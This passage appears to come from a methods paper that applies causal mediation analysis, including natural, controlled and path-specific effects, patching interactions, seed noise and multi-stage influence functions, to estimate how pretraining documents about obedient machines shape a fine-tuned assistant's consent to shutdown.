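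Ikram and VanderWeele expect the two patterns to occur together in many diseases. They also suggest that damage from a low exposure might lead to disease only while the exposure lasts, whereas damage from a high exposure might lead to disease by itself. Documents could behave similarly, so a split measured with a few copies of a story may not hold for thousands.

Correct calculations of the direct and mediated effects can also differ depending on whether documents are added or removed. The effects above describe adding documents to a corpus that lacks them, whereas leave-one-out attribution measures the effect of removing documents from a corpus that has them. Under mechanism C, adding the documents has no direct or mediated effect. But removing their contribution from either the base weights alone or the update alone changes the behaviour from 1 to 0. Each removal therefore has an effect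 of $-1$, and with an interaction of $+1$, the total effect is also $-1$.

### When to use a controlled or a natural effect

A controlled direct effect can use any update, including none at all. Write $\varnothing$ for no update. Then $Y(1,\varnothing)-Y(0,\varnothing)$ is the documents' effect on the base model, which researchers measure whenever they test a model before fine-tuning. The natural direct effect equals this base-model effect plus a correction:

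$$\underbrace{Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)}_{\text{direct}} = \underbrace{Y(1,\varnothing)-Y(0,\varnothing)}_{\text{on the base model}} + \underbrace{Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)-Y(1,\varnothing)+Y(0,\varnothing)}_{\text{reference interaction}}.$$

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the general form of the reference interaction. Here it measures moderation, meaning how much an update that the documents did not influence strengthens or weakens their effect. Under mechanism A, the base-model effect is 0 and the reference interaction is 1, so the direct effect comes entirely from the reference interaction.

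Controlled effects are useful to someone who will set the update. Suppose a company plans to add one published instruction-tuning update to several base models and wants to know whether the stories would affect the resulting models. It should measure the stories' effect with that update in place. If it is choosing between two updates, it should measure the effect under each, just as Pearl advises comparing the drug's effect with and without aspirin before deciding whether to encourage patients to take aspirin.

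Natural effects suit questions about why an existing assistant behaves as it does, because they use the updates that training actually produces. Pearl's example of a discrimination case has the same form. The court asks whether the employer would have decided differently if the applicant's sex had been different and everything else, including qualifications, had stayed the same. Fixing every applicant's qualifications at some standard level would answer a different question.

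Natural effects can also predict what would happen if someone blocked one route. Pearl describes a firm that wants to know how a decision would turn out if it hid the decision from a competitor. A developer could ask how the stories would affect the model if they had no influence on safety training. To arrange this, the developer could run safety training on a base model without the stories, then add the resulting update to the base model with them.

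The same graft can give a natural or a controlled effect, depending on whose fine-tuning recipe the question is about. The difference between Baines and colleagues' graft and the original public model is a natural direct effect for the public developer's recipe. For anyone with another recipe, it is a controlled effect, with the update fixed at the public developer's.

Random variation between training runs similarly makes the natural and controlled effects differ, because the natural effect combines each base model with the update from its own matched run, while the controlled effect uses the same update for every base model.

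Pearl also argues that direct effects matter because they can be more stable than total effects. A contraceptive pill may cause blood clots directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which themselves cause clots. Unlike its direct effect, its total effect depends on how likely the women in a population are to become pregnant. This argument is weaker for documents. Under mechanism A, the direct effect exists only because the usual fine-tuning recipe supplies $v=1$, so a new recipe could remove it.

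### Several stages of fine-tuning

An assistant usually goes through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and a researcher may want to know through which of these stages the documents affected it. Pearl defined effects along chosen paths for such cases. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, develop the idea using the example of the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and both medicines affect survival. A doctor might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took the same antibiotics they would have taken without AZT, while everything else responded to AZT as usual.

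A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when a new treatment acts only along a chosen set of arrows in the causal graph. Each variable receives its inputs along the chosen arrows as they would be under the new treatment, and its other inputs as they would be under the reference treatment. The same variable can pass its new value along one arrow and its reference value along another, so there is no need to hold the whole variable fixed.

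For two stages of fine-tuning, let $s_i$ be the update that supervised fine-tuning produces from base $i$, where $i$ is 1 with the documents and 0 without them. Let $r_{ij}$ be the update that reinforcement learning produces when it starts from base $i$ plus the supervised update $s_j$. The ordinary assistants are $Y(1, s_1, r_{11})$ and $Y(0, s_0, r_{00})$. There are four routes from the documents to the behaviour, and each has an effect when the other three stay at their reference values:

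| Route | Effect, relative to $Y(0,s_0,r_{00})$ |
|---|---|
| base weights only | $Y(1,s_0,r_{00})$ |
| supervised update only | $Y(0,s_1,r_{00})$ |
| reinforcement-learning update only | $Y(0,s_0,r_{10})$ |
| supervised update, then reinforcement-learning update | $Y(0,s_0,r_{01})$ |

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) uses a rule that produces these expressions by working backwards from the outcome. The rule assigns each variable the new treatment if the arrow leading into it is on the chosen path, and the reference treatment otherwise. The paper applies this rule to decisions that a person's sex may influence along both fair and unfair paths.

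The rule gives a feasible procedure for isolating the route through the reinforcement-learning update. The first step is to add the supervised update learned from the base without documents to the base with documents, then run reinforcement learning on the result to produce the update $r_{10}$. The second step is to add $r_{10}$ to the model that had supervised fine-tuning and no documents. Any change in behaviour shows the effect the documents had by altering reinforcement learning without altering the supervised stage.

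These four effects need not add up to the total effect, as Daniel and colleagues point out, so their shares of the sum are not shares of the total effect. Each effect has eight versions, because each of the other three routes can be set to either of two values. Of the 4,096 ways to pick one version of each effect, only 24 add up to the total, one for each order of switching on the four routes. With three stages of fine-tuning, there are eight routes and 40,320 orders.

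A complete analysis of two stages needs two base models, two supervised updates and four reinforcement-learning updates, which combine into 16 models. Whether experiments on separate training runs can recover path-specific effects depends on whether there is a "recanting witness", Avin and colleagues' term for a variable that has to take different values on different paths.

Daniel and colleagues suggest some ways to simplify. One is to average each effect over the 24 orders, although with two or more mediators they know of no intuitive interpretation for the average. Another is to merge routes. A researcher could group all the effects that pass through the supervised update, including those that then pass through reinforcement learning, and separate them from the effects that pass through reinforcement learning alone. Merging seems more useful for tracing documents, because each part still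 corresponds to a change someone could make to training.

### Patching and the curse of multiple mediators

Interpretability researchers already run a version of these experiments inside trained models. In activation patching, they run a model on one prompt and replace one component's output with its output on another prompt. The prompt is the treatment and the component is the mediator. They want to find out how much of the difference between the model's answers to the two prompts passes through that component.

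Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that the standard patching method measures the mediated effect plus the whole interaction. Researchers usually run the model on the original prompt and patch in a value from the altered prompt, which gives $Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)$ in the notation above. Patching in the opposite direction gives $Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)$, the mediated effect alone. Direction also matters for swapped updates, since replacing the update in the model that saw the documents gives a different quantity from adding that update to the model that did not.

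The difference can be large. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied a task in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, has to name the person who receives something in a sentence. The attention head (a component that moves information between words) with the largest mediated effect had an effect of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281. Its score under the standard method was therefore only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth instead of first. Across models and tasks, the rank correlation between the two directions of patching ranged from 0.10 to 0.996, with the highest value where the prompts differed by a single word.

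Ranking heads by the mediated effect alone caused other mistakes. Heads that detect repeated names scored near zero because their output is useful only when other heads are also responding to the original prompt. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure and interpret the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it.

They also show what determines its size. In a transformer, the output of a component adds to a running total that later layers read. If $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, the interaction is $\delta_M^\top \bar{H}\,\delta_B$, where $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the final output between the four cases. Base weights and updates also add together, so the same algebra gives

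$$\text{interaction} = \Delta\theta_0^\top\, \bar{H}_f\, \Delta u,$$

where $\Delta\theta_0$ is the change the documents make to the base weights, $\Delta u$ is the change they make to the update, and $\bar{H}_f$ is the average curvature of the behaviour $f$ with respect to the weights.

In the earlier one-weight example, the documents raised the base weight from 2 to 3 and reduced the update from 2 to 1.5. If the behaviour is the final weight, its curvature is 0 and there is no interaction. If the behaviour is the square of the final weight, its curvature is 2, and the formula gives $1 \times 2 \times (-0.5) = -1$. Direct calculation gives the same result, $20.25 - 25 - 12.25 + 16 = -1$.

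The interaction is a product of two changes, so it should shrink faster than either as the number of documents falls. It may be negligible for one document among millions if fine-tuning responds smoothly to small changes in the base model, but there is no reason to expect it to be negligible for a large synthetic corpus.

The number of interactions grows with the number of mediators. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of patching a group of components equals the sum of their individual effects, as the standard method measures them, plus an interaction for every subset of two or more. In the naming task, patching the 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified as the mechanism lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75, and patching the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Patching all 144 together lowered it by only 3.68, less than patching the 26 alone, because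 the interaction between the two groups was −2.52.

These numbers measure how components respond to prompts, so they are weak evidence of how large the interactions between training stages will be. But the theorem is algebraic and applies to any set of swapped parts. If a researcher divides a fine-tuning update by layer and swaps one layer at a time, the individual effects may not add up to the effect of swapping the whole update, which can only be found by swapping all the layers at once.

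## Assumptions needed to measure the split

A direct effect may not be measurable even when it is well defined. An effect is identifiable if an investigator's data and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. How much the investigator has to assume depends on which experiments they can run. A developer can retrain the model on different documents, while an outsider has to infer what other training would have produced using only released models.

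### What a developer can compute

Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because each patient experiences only one treatment at a time. To see how the drug works with the aspirin a patient would have taken without it, doctors would first have to observe the patient without the drug and then start again, which Pearl describes as "testing the same group of patients twice". The trial this requires is rarely possible. Researchers would have to observe a person under one treatment, return everything to its earlier state, and observe the same person under the other, as Andrews and Didelez (2020) describe in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*.

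A training run, however, can start again from the same initial weights. The developer can train both base models, with and without the stories about obedient machines, and graft the fine-tuning update from one onto the other. The developer can then measure the crossed outcome $Y(1,0)$ directly, provided the grafted model works properly.

The developer still has to decide what "without the stories" means. Deleting them shortens training and moves every later document to an earlier step. Banaei and colleagues avoided this by replacing text instead of adding or deleting it, but the choice of replacement also affects the result. If random web pages replace the stories, the comparison measures the effect of training on text about machines as well as the effect of obedience. Stories about the same machines doing unrelated work would isolate the effect of obedience better.

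Both base models also need the same fine-tuning recipe, with the same prompts, human-written examples, order and settings. Data that the base model generates for fine-tuning, such as its attempts at a task, may differ, but the rule for producing them should be the same. If engineers adjust the recipe after looking at each base model, their adjustments become part of the mediated effect. It is simpler to fix the recipe before training either base model.

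### Seed noise

Training runs on the same corpus produce different models if their random seeds differ. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures this seed noise as the standard deviation of a score across such runs, after averaging the last few checkpoints of each run.

Matching only the initial weights or only the data order does not much reduce the variation between training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the final loss of 300-million-parameter models had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) likewise reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on the same data in the same order.

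Matching both sources can also fail. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) trained two copies of a network with identical data order and other randomness, after slightly changing the weights of one copy. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. Replacing a document also changes the weights. If the stories come early in pretraining, the two runs may therefore end up about as different as runs with different seeds, in which case some of the difference in their shutdown answers will be unrelated to obedience.

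Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although more pretraining made some language models less so. Their stability is a good reason to place the stories in midtraining and start both runs from one checkpoint. Banaei and colleagues' results support this design. Two seeds of the same midtraining stage differed by an average of only 0.0001 nats per token (standard deviation 0.0075) on documents that neither run had seen. Their estimate of the effect of one exposure stayed at 0.022 when they used a run with another seed as the comparison.

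Those figures are for the probability of text, and behaviour after fine-tuning may vary more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model, changing the seed affected accuracy more than any change to the data or recipe. Detecting the largest effect of such a change, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds per version, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

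### Why one document is usually too few

Suppose that each matched pair of runs, one with the documents and one without, gives a difference in behaviour with mean $d$ and standard deviation $s$. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect with a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, a developer needs roughly

$$n \approx 6.2\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

pairs of runs. If one story has an effect a hundredth the size of $s$, the developer needs about 62,000 pairs. If a hundred such stories have effects that add up, about seven pairs are enough to detect the effect of the whole group.

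Researchers have measured the effects of single examples on small models, but this takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test on GPT-2 small that took 2,550 runs, because each of 50 seeds needed one model trained on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) found that, in small image classifiers, the noise from initial weights and batch order often exceeded the effect of one training image. It recommends trusting attribution only where the effect is consistently larger than the noise. Such cases existed but were rare.

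Removing a large group of documents can damage a model simply because the model has less to learn from. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) controls for this by removing a matched random group of the same size for comparison. In all 75 pairs of models, removing sentences that gave indirect evidence for a grammatical rule lowered accuracy more than removing the random group. Findings about groups are also more likely to hold in another training run than findings about individual blocks of data. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that its rankings of individual blocks applied to only one run, so it limits its claims across runs to whole families of data.

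Banaei and colleagues could rarely detect training on one document, but they needed only 13 matched pairs of documents to detect training on a collection. Thirteen stories may not be enough here. Each document in their study had its own outcome, the probability of its text, so a single pair of runs supplied thousands of observations. The obedience stories all affect the same outcome, the shutdown answer, so a pair of runs supplies one observation however many stories there are.

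Splitting the effect makes the estimates noisier. The direct effect compares two models, while the interaction combines results from four. If the noise in each model is independent and equal in size, the interaction has twice the variance of the direct effect and needs twice as many runs of each model for the same precision.

A developer who wants to know why one existing assistant consents to shutdown might consider other seeds irrelevant. *MAGIC* (2025) calls this "single-model" attribution and predicts almost perfectly how a particular model responds to the removal of random training data. With all randomness fixed, even a single story has an exact effect. But if replacing any early document would change the shutdown answer, the story's effect has little to do with its content. The developer can check this by replacing neutral documents of the same length at the same point in training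 and seeing whether the answer changes as much.

An average over seeds can also hide an effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models and examines how data change the whole distribution. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction modestly but greatly increased the spread of predictions. Similarly, an average consent rate of 50 per cent could mean that every assistant consents half the time, or that half always consent and the rest never do. The stories could change which of these is true without changing the average, so it is worth reporting each seed separately. Individual results would also reveal unusual runs. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained 45 small language models with new seeds in *PolyPythias* and found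 mostly consistent behaviour, with some outliers.

### What an outsider has to assume

Suppose an outsider examines many released assistants. For each one, the outsider records whether the corpus contained the stories ($D$), whether fine-tuning strengthened a tendency to defer to users ($M$), and whether the assistant consents in one fixed shutdown test ($Y$). The invented results are:

| Corpus | Fine-tuning strengthened deference | Consent where it did not | Consent where it did |
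|---|---|---|---|
| without stories | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| with stories | 60% | 20% | 70% |

Overall, 18 per cent of the assistants without stories consent, compared with 50 per cent of those with them. To estimate the direct effect, the outsider can use what Pearl's followers call the mediation formula:

$$P(Y_{1,M_0}=1) = \sum_m P(Y=1 \mid D=1, M=m)\,P(M=m \mid D=0).$$

Here $M_0$ is the value the mediator would have had without the stories. The formula reweights the assistants with stories so that deference is as common among them as among those without. The result is $0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 70 = 30$ per cent, which makes the direct effect 12 of the total 32 percentage points. This is correct only under several assumptions.

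One assumption is that no common cause explains the associations among the corpus, the fine-tuning and the behaviour. This is doubtful if the same laboratory chooses both the corpus and the fine-tuning data. A laboratory that worries about shutdown might add obedience stories and write more safety examples, so its assistants would consent to shutdown more often even if the stories had no effect. An earlier assistant could also be a common cause if it writes some of the pretraining text and ranks answers during fine-tuning, because its character can influence the new assistant in both ways. Even if laboratories included the stories at random, something else could affect both the mediator and the outcome. For instance, larger models might learn deference more easily and understand the shutdown test better.

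The formula also requires overlap, meaning every mediator value found among assistants without stories must also be possible among assistants with them. If the mediator is the entire fine-tuning update, there is no overlap in practice, because no released model combines the stories with an update learned without them. A coarse measure such as "deference strengthened" solves this problem, but then any other change from fine-tuning counts as part of the direct effect.

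The last assumption is cross-world independence, written $Y_{1,m} \perp M_0$. It means that the behavior of an assistant trained on the stories, at a given level of deference, is unrelated to how much deference the same run would have learned without them. It matters because, as Steen and Vansteelandt explain, the size of a mediated effect depends partly on whether the individuals whose mediator changes most are also most affected by that change.

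Andrews and Didelez show how cross-world independence can fail even without an ordinary common cause. They imagine a study of whether knee replacement improves quality of life by increasing walking speed. A gene makes people with natural knees walk more slowly, but an artificial knee removes this effect. The same gene causes worse scarring after surgery, which lowers quality of life. Among people without surgery, the gene affects quality of life only through walking speed. Among people with surgery, it doesn't affect walking speed. It therefore doesn't confound the relationship between walking speed and quality of life in either group. But the people who would have walked slowly without surgery are also more likely to have bad scars with it, which violates cross-world independence.

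*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) gives a similar example, about a treatment for river blindness, and shows that an experiment assigning both the treatment and the mediator at random would not reveal the problem. A chance feature of a model's initial weights could have the same effect as the gene, making fine-tuning less effective when the stories are absent and making the assistant less likely to act on its deference when they are present.

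Without cross-world independence, the data only limit the direct effect to a range. Robins and colleagues give the exact bounds for a mediator and outcome with two values each. For the table above, the bounds are −18 and +22 percentage points, so determining even the sign of the effect requires an assumption that the outsider cannot test. Collecting data on more assistants would not narrow the range.

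### The recanting witness

A more basic problem is that the stories can affect both fine-tuning and behaviour only through the base weights. This makes the base weights a "recanting witness", because isolating the direct effect would require them to have their values with the stories when they affect behaviour, but their values without the stories when they affect the fine-tuning update.

Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, describe four possible paths from a treatment to an outcome when there is a witness and a later mediator:

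- straight to the outcome
- through the witness only
- through the witness and then the mediator
- through the mediator only

Researchers generally cannot identify the separate effects of the two paths through the witness, even if they can observe every variable and there are no hidden common causes. These are the only two paths for pretraining documents. The outsider may be able to estimate the total effect, but cannot divide it between the two paths from observation alone.

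For example, suppose half of the base models whose corpus contained the stories have a concept of an obedient machine, and so do half of those whose corpus did not. Fine-tuning teaches consent only to models with the concept, and an assistant consents only if it has the concept and has learned to consent. Half the assistants in each group will consent.

The stories may have had no effect on any run. In that case, adding the update learned without the stories to the matching base model trained with them produces consent half the time, and the direct effect is zero. Or the stories may have given the concept to every run that would have lacked it and removed it from every run that would have had it. The crossed model then never has both the concept and the lesson, so it never consents, and the direct effect is −50 percentage points. The second possibility is far-fetched, but released models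 would look the same in both cases, because they don't show which model trained with the stories corresponds to which model trained without them. A developer who matches the runs knows which models correspond.

Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, show how to use two measurable proxies when the witness is hidden. Their method estimates the effect that reaches the mediator without passing through the witness. This estimate does not help here because documents have no path to the mediator that bypasses the witness.

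### Changing the treatment or the mediator

An investigator can avoid the recanting witness by defining the treatment as the base model rather than the documents. The investigator then asks what would happen if one particular base model replaced another, either in fine-tuning or as the weights that receive the update. The base weights no longer lie between the treatment and the two routes, and the investigator can answer the question directly from the four combinations $Y(b,u)$.

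A developer loses little by doing this, since the two base models differ only because of the documents and any divergence they caused. An outsider loses much more, because two released base models usually differ in many ways, and exchanging them doesn't isolate the effect of a few stories. Choosing one released model to represent the other "without the stories" also means guessing a correspondence that the data don't provide.

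Interventional effects keep the documents as the treatment but draw the mediator at random from its distribution in a group. In the example above, half of the base models with stories have the concept, and half of the updates learned without stories contain the lesson, so pairing them at random produces consent 25 per cent of the time. Random pairing gives the same rate for base models without stories, so the interventional direct effect is zero whichever history is true. The effect is identifiable, but it describes an unusual population, because random pairing breaks the link between an update and the base model that produced it. Ordinary assistants consent 50 per cent of the time because their updates come from their own base models.

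Le and colleagues examined a version that replaces the witness on one path with a random draw called its "recanting twin". The resulting effects equal the natural ones in some simple cases, such as a linear outcome with no interaction between the witness and the mediator. They also have the same sign as the natural effects if each path works in the same direction for every individual. In simulations without these simplifications, the two kinds of effect differed in sign in 5 to 43 per cent of cases, and in which path mattered more in 15 to 56 per cent, depending on the scenario. These differences depended strongly on how closely the witness's values with and without the treatment were related, which an outsider cannot observe.

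Random draws are also more practical for some mediators than others. Any base model can train on a dataset that another model generated, but a weight update can be applied only to a model with compatible weights.

### Separating the base model's two jobs

Robins and colleagues avoid cross-world comparisons by splitting the treatment into parts that could in principle be given separately. In their main example, the treatment is smoking, the mediator is high blood pressure and the outcome is a heart attack. They assume that nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the rest of the cigarette doesn't affect blood pressure. A person who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would then have a non-smoker's blood pressure but still suffer the other harms of smoking. Researchers could measure the heart attack risk for such people in an ordinary trial, and that risk gives the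 natural direct effect.

Effects defined this way are called separable effects. Existing data cover only people who receive both parts of a cigarette or neither, but researchers can predict outcomes for the other two combinations if blood pressure depends only on nicotine and if, among people with the same blood pressure, heart attacks depend only on the rest of the cigarette. More generally, no variable may respond directly to both parts, which is the equivalent of having no recanting witness. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, a trial of all four combinations can test the prediction.

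Splitting the stories into parts would not work, because every part of a story acts on the base weights first. But the base model has two jobs in many fine-tuning recipes: it supplies the initial weights, and it generates training data. Normally the same base model does both. A developer can give the jobs to different base models:

| Initial weights from the base | Data generated by the base | Result |
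|---|---|---|
| without stories | without stories | $Y_{00}$ (ordinary) |
| with stories | without stories | $Y_{10}$ (swapped) |
| without stories | with stories | $Y_{01}$ (swapped) |
| with stories | with stories | $Y_{11}$ (ordinary) |

The effect through the initial weights is $Y_{10}-Y_{00}$, and the effect through the generated data is $Y_{01}-Y_{00}$. The interaction is whatever remains of the total. The experiment has four steps:

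1. Midtrain two base models from one checkpoint with the same seed and data order, giving one the stories and the other their replacements.
2. Have each base model write the same number of answers to the same prompts. Filter both sets with one grader built on an unrelated model.
3. Fine-tune each base model on each set of answers, using the same settings and order of prompts.
4. Give all four assistants the same shutdown tests, then repeat the procedure with new seeds.

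If the stories change how many answers pass the filter, the two datasets will differ in size. That difference is part of the effect, so the main comparison should keep it. A second comparison with datasets of equal size would show how much the size difference matters.

Unlike the ordinary assistants, the swapped ones also learn from another model's answers, which might change their behaviour regardless of the stories' effect. A useful control is to pretrain two base models without the stories, using different seeds, and fine-tune one on the other's answers. Any change in consent would show the effect of unfamiliar data alone.

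In some recipes, the base model may also be the starting point for the reward model, or the reference model that limits how far fine-tuning can go. Robins and colleagues point out that a treatment may have parts that the proposed split leaves out, and that comparing the whole treatment with all the listed parts combined can reveal them. Here, the developer would compare the outcome of the ordinary pipeline with $Y_{11}$. If they differ, the base model is influencing fine-tuning in a way that the split leaves out.

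A large effect through the generated data would be especially useful to find, because a developer could read the answers, remove those that teach consent, or use them to train another model. An effect through the initial weights is harder to interpret, because it includes any change in what the model learns from identical answers. The experiment therefore doesn't replace a split based on the fine-tuning update, but it doesn't require the base models to have compatible weights, because it never adds one model's update to another's weights.

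An outsider could not reliably predict the swapped results from ordinary assistants. A peculiarity of one base model can affect both the answers it writes and how it behaves after fine-tuning, and Robins and colleagues warn that such common causes can make the prediction wrong even when the treatment splits cleanly. But an outsider with two matched base models and an open recipe could run the swap without repeating pretraining. Banaei and colleagues plan to release their midtrained checkpoints, and AI2's original run already provides the matching model. The inserted documents were mostly scientific papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts, so these models would be better for testing the method than for studying shutdown.

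The swap works best when the model generates all its answers before training, as in expert iteration or preference optimisation on a fixed dataset. For continuous reinforcement learning, a developer could record one model's attempts and train the other on them in the same order. But any difference in the second model's behaviour could then come from this change in training method as well as the stories.

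## Splitting the influence of a document to first order

Grafts and swaps need a second base model trained without the documents. An influence function needs only the weights from one training run, so a first-order version of the split would take far less compute and could score millions of documents separately. The ordinary influence function covers only one stage of training. Applying it to the pretraining and fine-tuning data together would assume that the final weights are optimal for both, as Bae, Lin and colleagues point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024). The calculation therefore has to follow a document's effect from the base weights to the final weights.

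### The derivation

Let $v$ be the change in the base weights $\theta_0$ per unit of extra weight on document $z$ in the pretraining loss. By the usual influence formula, $v = -H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta_0)$, where $H_{\text{pt}}$ is the Hessian of the pretraining loss. Let $g = \nabla f(\theta_1)$ be the gradient of the behaviour $f$ at the assistant's weights $\theta_1$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $\theta_1$ with respect to $\theta_0$. Each entry of $J$ is the rate at which one final weight changes with one base weight when the fine-tuning recipe stays the same.

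The document moves the base weights by $v$, so it moves the final weights by $Jv$ and the behaviour by $g^\top Jv$. That is the total effect. For the direct effect, the update $u$ stays fixed, so the final weights $\theta_0+u$ move by exactly $v$. For the mediated effect, only the update changes. Since $u = \theta_1-\theta_0$, its derivative with respect to the base weights is $J-I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Hence

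$$\underbrace{g^\top J v}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{g^\top v}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{g^\top (J-I)\,v}_{\text{mediated}}.$$

In the earlier one-weight example, fine-tuning moved the weight halfway to 6, so $J = 0.5$. Documents that raise the base weight by 1 have a direct effect of $1$, a mediated effect of $-0.5$ and a total effect of $0.5$, as before.

The direct effect uses the gradient of the behaviour at $\theta_1$, whereas an influence score for the base model alone uses the gradient at $\theta_0$. The difference between the two scores is the first-order version of the reference interaction.

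### What the missing interaction hides

For a document with extra weight $\epsilon$, the earlier interaction formula becomes approximately $\epsilon^2\, v^\top H_f\,(J-I)\,v$, where $H_f$ is the curvature of the behaviour. A first-order calculation drops this term because it shrinks with the square of $\epsilon$.

To first order, we no longer have to decide whether the interaction belongs with the direct or the mediated effect. The shares also no longer depend on the choice between log-odds and probability, because changing the scale multiplies $g$, and therefore every term, by the same number.

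First-order scores can be badly wrong when an effect needs both routes, as in Mechanism C, where the assistant needs the concept of an obedient machine at both steps. Let $b$ be the strength of the concept in the base model, let fine-tuning teach a lesson of strength $b$, and let consent be the product, $b^2$. The stories raise $b$ from 0 to 1, so consent also rises from 0 to 1. At $b=0$, the direct and mediated terms are both zero, so the estimated effect is zero. At $b=1$, each term is 1, so the estimate is 2, twice the true change. Researchers usually compute scores on an assistant whose pretraining included the documents, so they would overestimate the effect.

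The error also grows with the number of documents. If the interaction for one story is a ten-thousandth of its direct effect, the interaction for a thousand similar stories is about a tenth of their combined direct effect. Adding up a thousand separate scores omits this interaction, because the sum contains only first-order terms.

### Frozen layers

*Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) derives the first score for the influence of pretraining data on a fine-tuned model. In its simpler case, fine-tuning freezes the layers shared with the pretrained model and trains only a new final part, the head.

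Let $W$ be the shared weights, $\Theta$ the head and $F$ the fine-tuning loss. Training the head to its optimum makes $\nabla_\Theta F(W,\Theta)=0$. If a document shifts the shared weights by $v_W$, the head has to shift by some $\Delta\Theta$ that keeps this gradient at zero:

$$F_{\Theta\Theta}\,\Delta\Theta + F_{\Theta W}\,v_W = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta\Theta = -F_{\Theta\Theta}^{-1}F_{\Theta W}\,v_W.$$

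The subscripts on $F$ stand for second derivatives. The document's influence on the behaviour is then

$$\nabla_W f^\top v_W \;-\; \nabla_\Theta f^\top F_{\Theta\Theta}^{-1}F_{\Theta W}\,v_W.$$

The first term is the direct effect, in which the shared layers change and the head stays the same. The second is the mediated effect, in which the document changes what the head learns. Chen and colleagues note that the score has two such terms, but they were not interested in mediation and always add them together.

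The second term, the mediated effect, can cancel or amplify the direct effect. Suppose a network's output is $W\Theta$, where $W=2$ is a shared weight and $\Theta=3$ is a head weight that fine-tuning sets to make the output 6. If a document raises $W$ slightly, fine-tuning lowers $\Theta$ by 1.5 times as much. Per unit of change in $W$, the direct effect on the output is $+3$ and the mediated effect is $-3$, so the document has no net influence on the fine-tuning task. For a behaviour measured by $W-\Theta$, the direct effect is $+1$ and the mediated effect is $+1.5$, so fine-tuning amplifies the document's influence.

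This version of the split makes the fairly mild assumptions that the head reaches an optimum and that $F_{\Theta\Theta}$ is invertible. But it rarely applies to assistants, because their developers usually update all the layers.

### When all the weights move

When fine-tuning can change every weight, the base weights are only a starting point. Chen and colleagues note that if the fine-tuning loss had a single minimum, training to convergence would reach it from any start. Then $J$ would be zero, and the mediated effect would exactly cancel the direct effect. Real fine-tuning losses have many minima, and the researchers expected training to settle in one near the base weights. To represent this, they added a penalty on the distance between the final and base weights.

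Bao and colleagues applied the same idea to every weight of a language model. Suppose fine-tuning minimises

$$L_{\text{ft}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2,$$

where $L_{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuning loss and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the gradients cancel:

$$\nabla L_{\text{ft}}(\theta_1) + \alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0) = 0.$$

If the base weights move by $d\theta_0$, the final weights must move by some $d\theta_1$ that preserves this equality. With $H$ as the curvature of the fine-tuning loss at $\theta_1$, this gives $H\,d\theta_1 + \alpha\,d\theta_1 = \alpha\,d\theta_0$, and so

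$$J = \alpha\,(H+\alpha I)^{-1}.$$

(Chen and colleagues wrote their penalty without the half, so their $\alpha$ of 0.01 corresponds to 0.02 here.)

*Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues, 2019) had already proved an equivalent formula, $(I+H/\alpha)^{-1}$, for a different purpose: training starting weights from which a model could learn new tasks quickly. The influence of the starting weights fades as training takes more steps, so the method includes a penalty in the training itself to preserve it, and $\alpha$ is an actual setting of the algorithm. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, as *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) notes. In the two multi-stage methods, the penalty exists only in the analysis.

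In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $h$, the formula becomes $J = \alpha/(h+\alpha)$. This is the fraction of a document's push on the base weights that remains in the final weights:

| Curvature $h$ | $J$ with $\alpha=0.01$ | $J$ with $\alpha=0.1$ | $J$ with $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 9.9 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

With $\alpha=0.1$, fine-tuning leaves the push unchanged in the flat direction, halves it in the second and removes 99 per cent of it in the steep one. This is reasonable because the fine-tuning data constrain the steep direction tightly and the flat one not at all.

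### Fine-tuning can only cancel

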